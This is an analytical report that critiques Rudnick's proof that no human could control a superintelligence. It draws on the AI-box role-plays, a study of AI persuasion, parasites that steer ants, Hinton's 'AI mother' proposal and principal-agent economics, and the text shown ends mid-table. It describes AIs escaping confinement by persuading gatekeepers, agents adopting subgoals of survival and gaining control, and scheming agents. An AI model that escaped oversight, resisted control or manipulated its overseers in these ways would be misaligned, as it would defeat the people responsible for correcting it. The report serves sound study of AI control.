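# Whether capability-based arguments show that no human can control a system more intelligent than all humans

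## What is claimed, and what the words mean

This report examines the claim, made by some writers on artificial intelligence (AI), that no human could control a machine more intelligent than every human, whatever anyone invents. Many people who worry about such machines claim only that control would be difficult, or that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, defends the strongest version of the impossibility claim, with a ten-step proof that such control is logically impossible.

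This is a minority view, as Rudnick acknowledges. Most researchers propose ways to control such a machine, and so take for granted that some way could work. Few people had argued either side when Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He looked for academic publications devoted to whether the problem is solvable and found none, although Rudnick had finished a draft the year before. Yampolskiy had to piece the debate together from scattered remarks, many of them in blog posts and forum comments.

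### Who has said it

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control", because intelligent entities are by definition clever enough to get past any barriers people put up. Rudnick cites this remark as a forerunner of the proof. Other authors also rely on the phrase "by definition". Yampolskiy's collection of statements includes one from 2009 by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that superintelligent machines are by definition smarter than us, so we would not understand them and therefore could not control them. Telmo Menezes wrote in 2016 that superhuman intelligences are by definition able to escape any constraint of human design.

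De Garis and Menezes use "by definition" differently. De Garis puts only "smarter than us" into the definition, so the argument needs two further steps, from smarter to incomprehensible and from incomprehensible to uncontrollable, and either could fail. Menezes puts the escape itself into the definition. The conclusion is then certain but not very informative, because someone still has to show that a machine that merely thinks better than people would fit the definition.

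In *The Third Law*, the historian of technology George Dyson (2019) argues from complexity, listing three laws of AI. The first, Ashby's Law, named after the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The second, which Dyson credits to John von Neumann, is that a complex system is its own simplest description. The third is that any system simple enough to understand will be too simple to behave intelligently, and any system complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand. Dyson concludes that provably "good" AI is a myth and that people will have to take true AI on faith.

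Rudnick counts Dyson as an ally, arguing that nobody can control what nobody understands. It is not clear that Dyson's third law supports this. Dyson himself points out a loophole in the law, which is that someone could build a working brain without fully understanding how brains work. If building something does not require understanding it, Rudnick needs a separate argument to show that controlling it does. Ashby's Law looks like a better candidate for that argument than Dyson's third law.

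It is less clear that the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds this view. He imagined a human signing a contract with an AI. The AI could keep backup copies of itself in many places, so nobody could imprison or kill it, and the human would have no penalty with which to enforce the contract. But Rudnick quotes him as calling it "systematically difficult" to make an AI want what people want it to want, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

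Older versions of the claim rely on speed as much as on intelligence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". His example was the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a duller Roman master, but his main argument is about time. Checkers programs could already outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so too late, just as a driver who reacts slowly hits the wall. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used speed to argue against relying on confinement to control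 a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the masters would then be nearly two years for the prisoner, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical", not impossible. He made a weaker claim about building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would then favor the rivals. This is a prediction about what people would choose to build, and it allows that the rules might work.

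### Superintelligence

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Rudnick adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, in which a superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many general cognitive domains, including strategic planning and psychological modeling. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human player at the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one task. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rudnick uses to mean a machine that only matches humans in many domains, does not qualify either.

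Good's and Bostrom's definitions are not equivalent, although Rudnick thinks the choice between them makes no difference because both make the machine essentially more intelligent than all humans. Good's machine beats everyone at everything. Bostrom's definition requires superiority only in "very many" domains, so a machine could meet it and still lose to someone in a domain that matters for control. Both definitions also seem to compare the machine with individual people, which would leave open how it would fare against a laboratory, a government or humanity working together.

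Following Bostrom, Rudnick distinguishes two ways a system can be more intelligent: speed and quality. An ordinary adult mind running 10,000 times faster would have about a week to think for each minute on a chess opponent's clock. A mind of higher quality thinks better, as a human thinks better than an ant, which could not play chess at any speed. Vinge called greater speed alone "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight, however fast it ran, but his example of the prisoner requires only greater speed.

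Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So he did not regard such a machine as uncontrollable by definition.

### Control

The control problem, a term Rudnick takes from Bostrom, is the problem of how the makers of a superintelligence could ensure that it does what they want. Rudnick stresses that this means whatever they want, so a machine that behaved well of its own accord would not be a solution. Its idea of good behavior might also differ from ours. In Rudnick's example, it might decide that the most ethical course is to release a gas that leaves people unable to feel anything but happiness.

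Proposed solutions fall into two groups. Capability control restricts what a system can do, by isolating it, fitting an off switch, or setting tripwires that shut it down when it misbehaves. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it does not try to do harm even when it could. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure, and thinks makers would probably have to set the system's goals while designing it, not after switching it on.

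The difference matters for the arguments from cleverness. Kurzweil's barriers and Vinge's locked house are both cases of capability control, and both men picture a machine that wants to get out. If its makers had successfully chosen what it wants, humans would not have to outwit it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes, concede that controlling a far more intelligent system may be nearly impossible if it is trying to escape. But they add that the designers decide its goals, and that extra intelligence is no threat in a machine that strives only to help people reach their own goals. Designers may not be able to choose a machine's goals that reliably, but a proof that control is impossible would have to show that nobody could.

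Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control and illustrates them with a self-driving car. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that he is probably looking for a restroom, and pulls over at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car stops at the gym without being told to, because its software predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

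Yampolskiy argues that nobody should want explicit control of a powerful machine, since human orders are ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. Under delegated control, the AI is in charge. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He concludes that no kind of control gives people both control and safety with complete certainty. He accepts that partial control may be possible in some situations, but thinks it would usually not be enough.

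Rudnick uses a much less demanding definition of control. In the proof, whoever solves the control problem can limit the machine in some way, which means shrinking the set of actions it can or will take. The passenger's order does this under explicit, implicit and aligned control, because it rules out continuing to drive. Under delegated control the passenger limits nothing, though the car's designer may have done so. The less demanding definition makes impossibility harder to prove, because Rudnick has to show that people cannot have even a little control, whereas Yampolskiy has to show only that they cannot have everything they would want from it.

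Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain at length in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This definition leaves out control over machines. People might stay in control of their food supply, in this sense, without commanding any AI, and they might lose control because of systems far below superintelligence. The definition is useful for thinking about what people stand to lose, but it does not answer Rudnick's question of whether a human can limit one particular kind of machine.

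### Impossible in what sense

A reductio ad absurdum, or reductio for short, assumes a claim, derives a contradiction from it and concludes that the claim is false. For example, if there were a largest whole number, adding 1 to it would give a larger one, so there is no largest whole number. Rudnick's proof is a reductio that assumes humans have solved the control problem.

The conclusion is about possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In one of them, for example, the Earth has two moons. Something logically impossible holds in no possible world. Yampolskiy's example is an order to draw a four-sided triangle. Physical impossibility is weaker, since it depends on our world's laws of nature. Faster-than-light travel, an example from Chin and colleagues, is physically impossible, but a world with other laws might allow it. Practical impossibility is weaker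 still, since the thing is logically and physically possible but people cannot reliably do it. Another example from Chin and colleagues is winning the lottery without cheating. Somebody usually wins, but nobody can count on winning.

Writers easily slip between these senses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety researcher, noticed that he had been hearing people use "impossible" both for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and for "I can't see any way to do that." In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense. Vinge's "impractical" is also an everyday use, and Rudnick concedes that Kurzweil's "impossible" may be one too. Rudnick, however, uses "impossible" in the full logical sense.

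Yudkowsky also pointed out that calling safe superintelligence impossible in theory is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample refutes it. A coherent story in which a human limits a superintelligence would refute a claim of logical impossibility, even if the story broke the laws of physics.

As of December 2026, no AI system exceeds all humans in every domain, and none fits Bostrom's looser definition either, although AI systems surpass human experts in parts of mathematics and have proved theorems that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. The absence of such a system is no obstacle for Rudnick, whose argument starts from definitions and requires no investigation of the world. But anyone who holds that control is physically or practically impossible has to reason from animals, people and present-day programs to something nobody has observed.

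## A ten-step proof that humans cannot control a superintelligence

Rudnick's proof is in an unpublished manuscript on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. Rudnick marked it "Final Draft" and dated it November 5, 2019. Nobody seems to have published a reply. The journal version of Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* has a bibliography of more than 200 items that includes Kurzweil, de Garis and Menezes, but not Rudnick. Still, the proof is short and explicit enough for readers to check it themselves.

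### The steps

In paraphrase, Rudnick argues as follows:

1. A superintelligence is essentially more intelligent than all humans.
2. Let x be a superintelligence.
3. Whoever solves the control problem can in some way limit what x can do.
4. So if humans solve it, at least one human has a way of limiting x.
5. Whatever limits what x can do is at least as intelligent as x.
6. Suppose that humans have solved the control problem. Then, by step 4, at least one human has limited x.
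7. By step 5, that human is at least as intelligent as x.
8. But then, by step 1, x is not a superintelligence.
9. This contradicts step 2.
10. So the supposition in step 6 is false, and there is no possible world in which humans solve the control problem.

Steps 2 and 6 only set up the reductio, and steps 7 to 10 carry it out. The premises are steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. To write them compactly, let S(x) mean that x is a superintelligence, H(y) that y is human, L(y, x) that y limits what x can do, and K(x) that humans have solved the control problem for x. The sign □ means "in every possible world", ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is".

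- Step 1: □ ∀x ∀y (S(x) ∧ H(y) → x > y). In every possible world, every superintelligence is more intelligent than every human.
- Steps 3 and 4: □ ∀x (S(x) ∧ K(x) → ∃y (H(y) ∧ L(y, x))). If humans have solved the control problem for a superintelligence, some human limits it.
- Step 5: □ ∀x ∀y (S(x) ∧ L(y, x) → y ≥ x). Whatever limits a superintelligence is at least as intelligent as it is.
- Conclusion: □ ¬∃x (S(x) ∧ K(x)). No possible world contains a superintelligence for which humans have solved the control problem.

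In this form the proof is valid. If a possible world contained a superintelligence for which humans had solved the control problem, some human in that world would limit the machine. By step 5, that human would be at least as intelligent as the machine, but by step 1, the machine would be more intelligent than that human. This is a contradiction, so there is no such world.

The boxes in front of the premises mark them as claims about every possible world. If step 5 were true in our world but false in another, Rudnick could conclude that no human will control a superintelligence in our world, but not that control is logically impossible. Evidence about what happens in our world, however good, cannot establish such a premise.

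Rudnick's wording is looser than the symbols in steps 4 and 6. Step 4 is about having a way to limit the machine, whereas step 6 is about having limited it, and a human could have a way to limit the machine without using it. This is easy to fix. If a human has a way to limit the machine, there is a possible world in which he uses it, and the contradiction arises in that world.

The move from "humans" to "at least one human" in step 4 is harder to fix. A laboratory or a government might be able to limit a machine that none of its members could limit alone. *The intelligence explosion revisited*, an article in the journal *Foresight*, argues that runaway machine improvement faces constraints that would let human organizations control AI. If an organization did the limiting, step 5 would imply only that the organization is at least as intelligent as the machine. This contradicts step 1 only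 if "more intelligent than all humans" means more intelligent than all of them working together. Rudnick could stipulate that meaning, but the proof would then cover only machines that can outthink humanity as a whole.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, he recognizes a collective form of superintelligence besides speed and quality. It consists of many smaller intellects, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organizes them better. Rudnick leaves out this collective form. The guide also mentions that companies and governments are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target, the company can react only as fast as an employee can, but its managers may have spent months working out procedures and incentives so that the employee is there and ready. Similarly, a group that sets limits on a machine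 in advance does not have to outpace it later.

Leaving groups aside, steps 3 and 4 mostly explain what solving the control problem means. Rudnick recognizes that the argument depends mainly on steps 1 and 5. He expects resistance to both, but thinks anyone who accepts them must accept the conclusion.

### More intelligent by definition

Rudnick defends step 1 mainly by definition, because a machine would not count as a superintelligence if any human outperformed it. He compares this to the claim that Socrates could not have been anything other than human.

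The comparison goes further than the proof requires. Rudnick uses the modal account of essential properties, on which a property is essential to a thing if the thing has it in every possible world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties*, analytic metaphysicians mostly used the word this way in the second half of the 20th century, though most now reserve it for properties that are part of what a thing is. On the modal account, no particular machine is essentially more intelligent than all humans. Rudnick thinks a superintelligence would probably begin as a simpler program that improves itself. Its makers could have switched that program off in its first week, so in some possible world the same machine exists but never outperforms anyone. Similarly, a chess champion must have won the title, but the person who won it could have lost.

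This does not weaken the proof, because step 1 only has to mean that whatever counts as a superintelligence in a given world outperforms the humans in that world, and the definition can guarantee this.

Rudnick also argues that a machine with either of two "superpowers", speed or quality, would outperform all humans. The case for speed is straightforward, since digital components, in the reading guide's summary of Bostrom, could be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Quality is less simple because a quality superintelligence, as the guide describes it, can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice but is not necessarily better or faster at the tasks people can do.

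The contradiction arises only if "more intelligent" in step 1 and "at least as intelligent" in step 5 refer to the same scale. Suppose there are 100 separate cognitive domains and a machine greatly outperforms everyone in 95 of them, which would presumably satisfy Bostrom's "very many". A human might still limit the machine by being better at one of the other five. He would be at least as intelligent as the machine in that domain, and the machine would still be a superintelligence, so there would be no contradiction. Rudnick could rule this out by using Good's stricter definition, but then the proof would not cover a machine that meets only Bostrom's.

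### The capability premise and the speed of light

Step 5, the capability premise, is much more doubtful. It is equivalent to the claim that nothing less intelligent than a superintelligence can limit it. Humans are less intelligent than a superintelligence by definition, so anyone who doubts Rudnick's conclusion already has a reason to doubt this premise. The premise therefore needs independent support.

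As worded, the premise is false. The speed of light has no intelligence, but it limits what every machine can do, including a superintelligence, because no machine can send a signal or a probe faster than light.

Restricting the premise to agents, meaning things that act on purpose, would not fully repair it, because Rudnick's own discussion of the speed of light supplies a counterexample that involves agents. He points out that people who build a superintelligence on Earth confine its actions to the region that light from Earth can reach. The builders are agents less intelligent than the machine, yet they have limited what it can do, if only by choosing where to put it. Rudnick calls such a limit insignificant and rewrites steps 3 and 5 to concern only significant control, meaning limits that exist only because someone imposed them and that last as long as the machine does. This change excludes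 the speed of light, which nobody imposed, but it does not explain why imposing a significant limit should require at least equal intelligence.

### The threshold conjecture

Rudnick claims only that limiting a superintelligence takes at least equal intelligence, because he knows of a fungus that controls ants. Restricting the premise to superintelligences makes it harder to refute, since a counterexample would have to involve a superintelligence and none exists yet. But he then needs to explain why only an equal could limit a superintelligence when a fungus can limit an ant.

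Rudnick thinks the true answer is "unknown", but he offers a conjecture. Consciousness seems to appear in creatures with enough brain power, and perhaps there is similarly a further threshold of intelligence above which nobody can impose limits without sufficient intelligence of their own.

Rudnick rightly presents this as a guess, but a claim that might be true cannot support the conclusion that something is impossible in every possible world. The comparison with consciousness also seems weak, because whether a creature is conscious is a fact about that creature, while whether one party can limit another depends on both of them and on their surroundings.

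The threshold also does not match the definition of superintelligence. The threshold is supposed to be a fixed level of intelligence somewhere above ours, whereas superintelligence is defined relative to humans. Rudnick's conclusion covers every possible world, including worlds where humans are much less intelligent than we are. In a world where no human ever gets beyond the mind of a five-year-old in our world, a machine with the mind of a brilliant adult would count as a superintelligence. But it would be below the threshold, so the conjecture gives no reason to think that those humans could not limit it.

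Rudnick could avoid this by tying the definition to humans as they actually are. Bostrom's wording, which Rudnick quotes, compares the machine with "the best current human minds". But then step 1 fails, because in some possible worlds humans are far more intelligent than current ones and could match the machine. To avoid both problems, Rudnick would have to require that a superintelligence outperform all the humans in its own world and also lie above the threshold. The proof would then work only for machines of that kind, and nobody has shown that the threshold exists.

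Besides the conjecture, Rudnick supports the premise by comparing control to a game of chess against a superhuman program, in which only intelligence counts. He also argues that since even people can think of ways a machine might escape the boxes they propose, a superintelligence will surely think of ways that nobody can anticipate. He concludes that the only remedy is more raw intelligence. This is a good reason to distrust any particular box. But although a more intelligent system is better at finding the exits that exist, it does not follow that every box has one.

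Yampolskiy points out that nobody has formally proved that people can control a superintelligence. This does not support the capability premise either, because control could be possible even though nobody has proved it.

### The AI-box experiments

Rudnick imagines a superintelligence at the bottom of the ocean, with a text terminal on the surface as its only link to people. He thinks it would still "almost certainly" escape, and his evidence is a pair of role-plays known as the AI-box experiments.

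One person plays an AI inside a sealed computer, and another plays the gatekeeper, who can let it out. They communicate only by typing, and the AI player tries to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI. If he fails, he pays the gatekeeper a small sum. Yudkowsky's page on the experiments describes two runs, both in 2002, in which he played the AI. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March, for $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Rudnick mentions only the $10. The players had to talk for at least two hours and agreed to keep the conversation secret.

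Rudnick reports that both gatekeepers let Yudkowsky out, but leaves out the later runs. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that people began offering him thousands of dollars to try it on them, and that he played three more times. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped, with three wins in five. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing*, Justin Corwin did 26 runs, and his gatekeepers did not give in every time. Corwin approached his gatekeepers himself and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours.

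Yudkowsky designed the game to answer people who said they could not imagine anything that would persuade them to open the box. Two wins are quite effective for that purpose, because they show that someone can feel sure of refusing and still give in. Rudnick combines these wins with Bostrom's principle that a superintelligence can do whatever a human can, which implies that a superintelligence could also have persuaded Russell and McFadzean. But the capability premise is about every possible gatekeeper, and a few failures cannot show that all of them would fail.

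The experiments also test the wrong comparison. Both players were human and presumably close in intelligence, so Yudkowsky's wins suggest that a gatekeeper can fail against a prisoner of roughly equal intelligence. They do not show that a less intelligent gatekeeper must fail, which is the capability premise. Testing it would require putting gatekeepers in charge of much more intelligent prisoners and seeing whether any gatekeeper held out. The two games Yudkowsky lost do not refute the premise either, since he is not a superintelligence.

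The evidence is also limited because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. He thought readers would say that the same words would never have worked on them. But without the conversations, nobody else can examine why the gatekeepers gave in or judge how many other people would have. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

His rules, most of which he wrote down after the second run, also give the gatekeeper less freedom than a real one might have. A single gatekeeper must keep talking until the agreed time is up and may not consult friends. Yudkowsky suggested that others try a version in which the AI has to persuade a majority of a committee, or every member. That would be closer to how a laboratory could guard a dangerous machine, and would test whether a group can hold out when one person would not.

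There is now far better evidence that machines can out-persuade people in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the AI models raised agreement by about 13 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Debaters were still about 4 points behind after they had practiced against the AI that had beaten them and seen what it would have written in their place.

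These results support Rudnick's worry about text terminals better than a handful of role-plays could, especially since the AI models tested were not superintelligent. But they fall well short of establishing the capability premise. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average shifts in policy opinions, not whether an AI could get someone to break a firm resolution. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, so about half did not.

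Another result counts against the idea that only intelligence matters. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, even though the models were as capable as before. The designers of a box could impose the same limits on the machine inside it. It is unknown whether that would be enough against a superintelligence, which might persuade people with very few words.

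### A still more intelligent machine

In Rudnick's argument, whether something can control a superintelligence depends on how intelligent it is compared with the superintelligence. He allows that a "super-superintelligence" could limit an ordinary one, because it could anticipate the ordinary one's defenses just as the ordinary one could anticipate ours. His abstract is therefore stronger than his argument, because it calls all superintelligent minds uncontrollable by definition. Kurzweil also makes no exception for a more intelligent controller when he says that intelligence is inherently impossible to control.

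People could not easily use this exception to control a superintelligence. They would have to make the stronger machine guard the weaker one, and by the capability premise they cannot limit the stronger machine either. It might guard the weaker machine of its own accord, but then humans would not have solved the control problem.

The exception makes the proof more dependent on the threshold conjecture. If a superintelligence were uncontrollable because of something in its own nature, a stronger mind could not control it either. So Rudnick has to say that humans cannot control it because of the gap in intelligence. But he has already accepted, in the case of the fungus and the ant, that the less intelligent can sometimes control the more intelligent. Only the threshold distinguishes that case from the case of a human and a superintelligence.

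## Parasites, infants and employers: less intelligent parties that hold control

Less intelligent parties sometimes limit more intelligent ones, as the fungus does the ant. Infants also limit what their mothers do, and people who hire experts limit the experts. These cases show how a less intelligent party can gain control, which helps in judging whether greater intelligence would be enough to break that control. They cannot directly refute the capability premise, because none of them involves a superintelligence.

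### The fungus and the ant

*Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* is a group of closely related fungi that infect carpenter ants. An infected ant first communicates less with its nestmates, then stops foraging and leaves the nest, where other ants might detect and destroy the fungus. It climbs a plant, bites into a leaf or twig and dies there with its jaws locked. The fungus grows a stalk out of the dead ant's head and drops spores on the ants that forage below. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected ants in a Thai rainforest that had come down from canopy nests to bite the veins of low leaves. The ants died about six hours after biting, and their jaw muscles had wasted away.

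Rudnick's account of how the fungus does this relies on *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, a 2017 imaging study by Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues. To find out where the fungus is when the ant bites, they cut infected ants into 50-nanometer slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope, and trained a neural network to tell fungal cells from ant cells. For comparison, they infected other ants with a common fungus that kills insects without steering them. They found *Ophiocordyceps* cells in the head, thorax, abdomen and legs, and many had joined into networks around the muscle fibers. There were none in the brain, although they were crowded just outside it. David Hughes, the senior researcher, compared the fungus to a puppeteer pulling a marionette's strings, according to Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left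 intact by fungal parasite*.

Rudnick infers that the fungus uses capability control rather than motivation selection, meaning it works the ant's muscles directly without changing what the ant wants. But a brain with no fungal cells may still contain chemicals from the fungus. Hughes himself said earlier work pointed to chemical changes in the brain, and he suspected the fungus preserves the brain to keep the ant alive until it bites.

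Later research supports the chemical route. In *The First of Us*, Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025) identified the first fungal molecule linked to a change in the ants' behavior. It is a small protein whose gene is roughly 350 times as active while the ant is climbing as when the fungus grows in a laboratory culture. The protein binds to channels in nerve cells, especially in sensory tissue. Ants injected with it spent more time near pads soaked in citronella oil, which normally repels them. They also touched other ants with their antennae less often and clustered less with nestmates, and some attacked nestmates. The injections had no detectable effect on how the ants moved, so this protein may help explain why an infected ant leaves its nest, but not why it bites. Other molecules are probably involved. A 2025 review, *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, describes computer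 predictions that 16 fungal proteins and peptides bind to 33 ant receptors, many of them for signaling chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin.

The fungus seems to interfere with the ant's senses as well as its movement. Beckerson and colleagues suggest that an ant with a dulled sense of smell may rely more on sight, which could contribute to its climbing toward the light. If so, the ant is still partly steering itself, using information that the fungus has altered.

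The lancet fluke, a parasitic flatworm, controls ants only intermittently. In cool conditions an infected ant clamps its jaws onto a plant, where a grazing animal may swallow it. If none does, the ant lets go after several hours, returns to its nest and repeats this on later days. Li, Goater and Wasmuth (2026), in *Ant brain metabolomics reveals contrasting purine and amine dynamics*, found 22% less serotonin and 16% less tyramine, another signaling chemical, in the brains of infected ants. Such an intermittent limit would probably not be significant control in Rudnick's sense. The fungus comes closer because its final grip lasts until the ant dies.

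Neither parasite plans anything. Over many generations, natural selection favored fungi whose chemicals happened to move ants to good places for spreading spores. The fungus also has the advantage of being inside the ant, which cannot remove it. A somewhat cleverer ant would be no better off unless its cleverness let it remove the fungus or block its chemicals.

### Is the restriction to superintelligences principled?

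Rudnick calls zombie ants a good reason to restrict the capability premise to superintelligences, but restricting a claim to avoid a counterexample is a warning sign. Suppose someone claims that all swans are white, learns of black swans in Australia, and replies that he meant only the swans on islands that nobody has visited. Nothing known contradicts his new claim, but the white swans at home are now only weak evidence for it. Similarly, the capability premise sounds plausible because, among the creatures we know, the more intelligent usually get the better of the less intelligent. If exceptions among those creatures do not count against the premise, the usual pattern cannot count for much in its favor.

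A narrower claim can still be principled if something about the narrower group explains why it has no exceptions. Rudnick's explanation is that ants cannot escape the fungus, but we can expect a superintelligence to escape whatever we build, so at a high enough level of intelligence there is "less wiggle room" for this sort of control. This explanation has some merit, since humans have freed themselves from many parasites by detecting infections and developing drugs, and ants can do neither.

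But humans escape such control unevenly. A flu virus has no intelligence, yet it can keep a virologist in bed for a week. An anesthetist who knows more about anesthesia than anyone alive will still fall asleep when a less expert colleague injects the drug. She could have refused the injection beforehand, but her knowledge can't help her once the drug is working. The human case suggests that more intelligent creatures find more ways to escape control, given time and access to the means. It doesn't suggest that there is a level of intelligence above which every limit imposed by less intelligent parties fails. Rudnick's argument depends on such a level, and for now his restriction looks ad hoc, though it may still be true.

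### The infant and its mother

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, put the chance of an AI apocalypse within 30 years at 10 to 20% on BBC Radio 4, according to HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years*. He asked how many examples anyone knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". The only one he could think of was a mother and her baby, and ZME Science quotes him as adding that "evolution put a lot of work into allowing the baby to control the mother".

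By August 2025 Hinton was proposing the exception as a solution. Fortune (2025) reports that he told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thought developers should therefore make such systems care about people rather than try to dominate them. He said the right model was "a mother being controlled by her baby" and warned, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Because people can fire an assistant but not their mother, he also wants "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", as quoted by TechCentral.ie.

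Hinton kept making this argument through 2026. At a summit in New York, he called for maternal instincts in AI, and cognitive scientists there disputed the idea (TechNews, *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？*, 2026). In September he said that a more intelligent AI might be safer if its main concern were our well-being, but that at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, 2026). In October he told an interviewer at a science festival in Tenerife that we are "toast" unless developers make AI that really cares about us (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*).

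The obvious objection is that the baby is not really in control. A newborn cries when it is hungry, but it did not arrange for crying to distress anyone. Hinton partly makes this objection himself. He told The Spectator that the mother is "wired so that she can't stand the baby crying", and that she cares about the baby's welfare anyway. The infant does contribute something. Natural History's *Mothers and Others* describes how newborns cry within minutes of birth, look back at faces that come close, and may even imitate their expressions. But these signals would achieve little with an adult who did not care. The mother has to want to pick up her baby even before her milk comes in and brings further hormonal changes.

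An infant whose crying wakes its mother is in much the same position as a child who stops an escalator by pressing the emergency button, which works only because engineers connected it to a brake. In the weak sense of control that Rudnick starts from, the child limits the escalator and the infant limits its mother, because a mother who cannot bear the crying will not sleep through it. If the credit belongs to whatever gave the mother her motives, it goes to natural selection, which has no intelligence. That does not support the idea that control requires intelligence, although Rudnick could reply that he is concerned only with agents.

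The objection is stronger against Hinton's proposal. Evolution gave human mothers the instincts that let infants control them, but people would have to build such instincts into an AI themselves, and Entrepreneur reports that Hinton does not know how to do this. Natural selection acted on a very large number of mothers, and it could continue when some failed because others cared for their young. The makers of a superintelligence might not be able to recover from even one failure. The philosopher Paul Thagard adds that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms, as TechCentral.ie reports. This makes it unlikely that anyone could copy the instinct unchanged into a computer. It does not rule out producing the same concern by other means, just as airplanes fly without feathers.

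Hinton also told The Spectator that the gap in intelligence between mother and baby is smaller than the gap between future machines and us. It is unclear how much this matters, since a newborn is much less intelligent than a ten-year-old, yet most mothers will get up at night more readily for the newborn. When the less intelligent party has control because of what the more intelligent party wants, a wider gap does not necessarily weaken that control. The gap would matter if it gave the more intelligent party new ways to change what it wants. Whether a machine that can rewrite its code would keep the motives its makers gave it is a separate problem.

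Even a perfectly caring mother takes scissors away from a child who wants them. Hinton's AI mother would be closest to Yampolskiy's delegated control, in which the machine decides what is good for the passenger. If all went well, the people in its care would be safe but not in command, so Hinton's proposal would not solve the control problem as Rudnick defines it. Still, if its makers had built in that care, and it ruled out harming people, they would have limited something more intelligent than themselves, which is impossible if the capability premise is true.

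### Employers and experts

Unlike parasites and infants, employers design the means by which they control others. A homeowner who hires a roofer usually knows less about roofs than the roofer, and cannot easily tell whether the old roof needed replacing. Economists call the person who delegates the work the principal and the person who does it the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the agent knows or does something that the principal cannot see. The agent can then earn an agency rent, which is extra income from this hidden knowledge or action.

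Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that economists have long studied such conflicts of interest, and suggest using that research to think about AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals, and argues that economists had already defined several of the behaviors that AI researchers have recently named.

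Economists have found ways for a principal to get honest information from agents who know more. One of the simplest is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. Suppose a woman inherits a painting and doesn't know what it would sell for. Three expert dealers are interested. It is worth $9,000 to Ada, $7,000 to Ben and $4,000 to Cleo, and each knows only their own figure. If she asks them what it is worth, all three have a reason to name a low number. So she announces that each dealer must submit one sealed bid, and that the highest bidder gets the painting but pays the second-highest bid.

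Ada's bid now decides whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. Her profit depends on the highest bid among her rivals:

| Ada's bid | Highest rival bid $5,000 | Highest rival bid $7,000 | Highest rival bid $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,500 | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $9,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $11,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |

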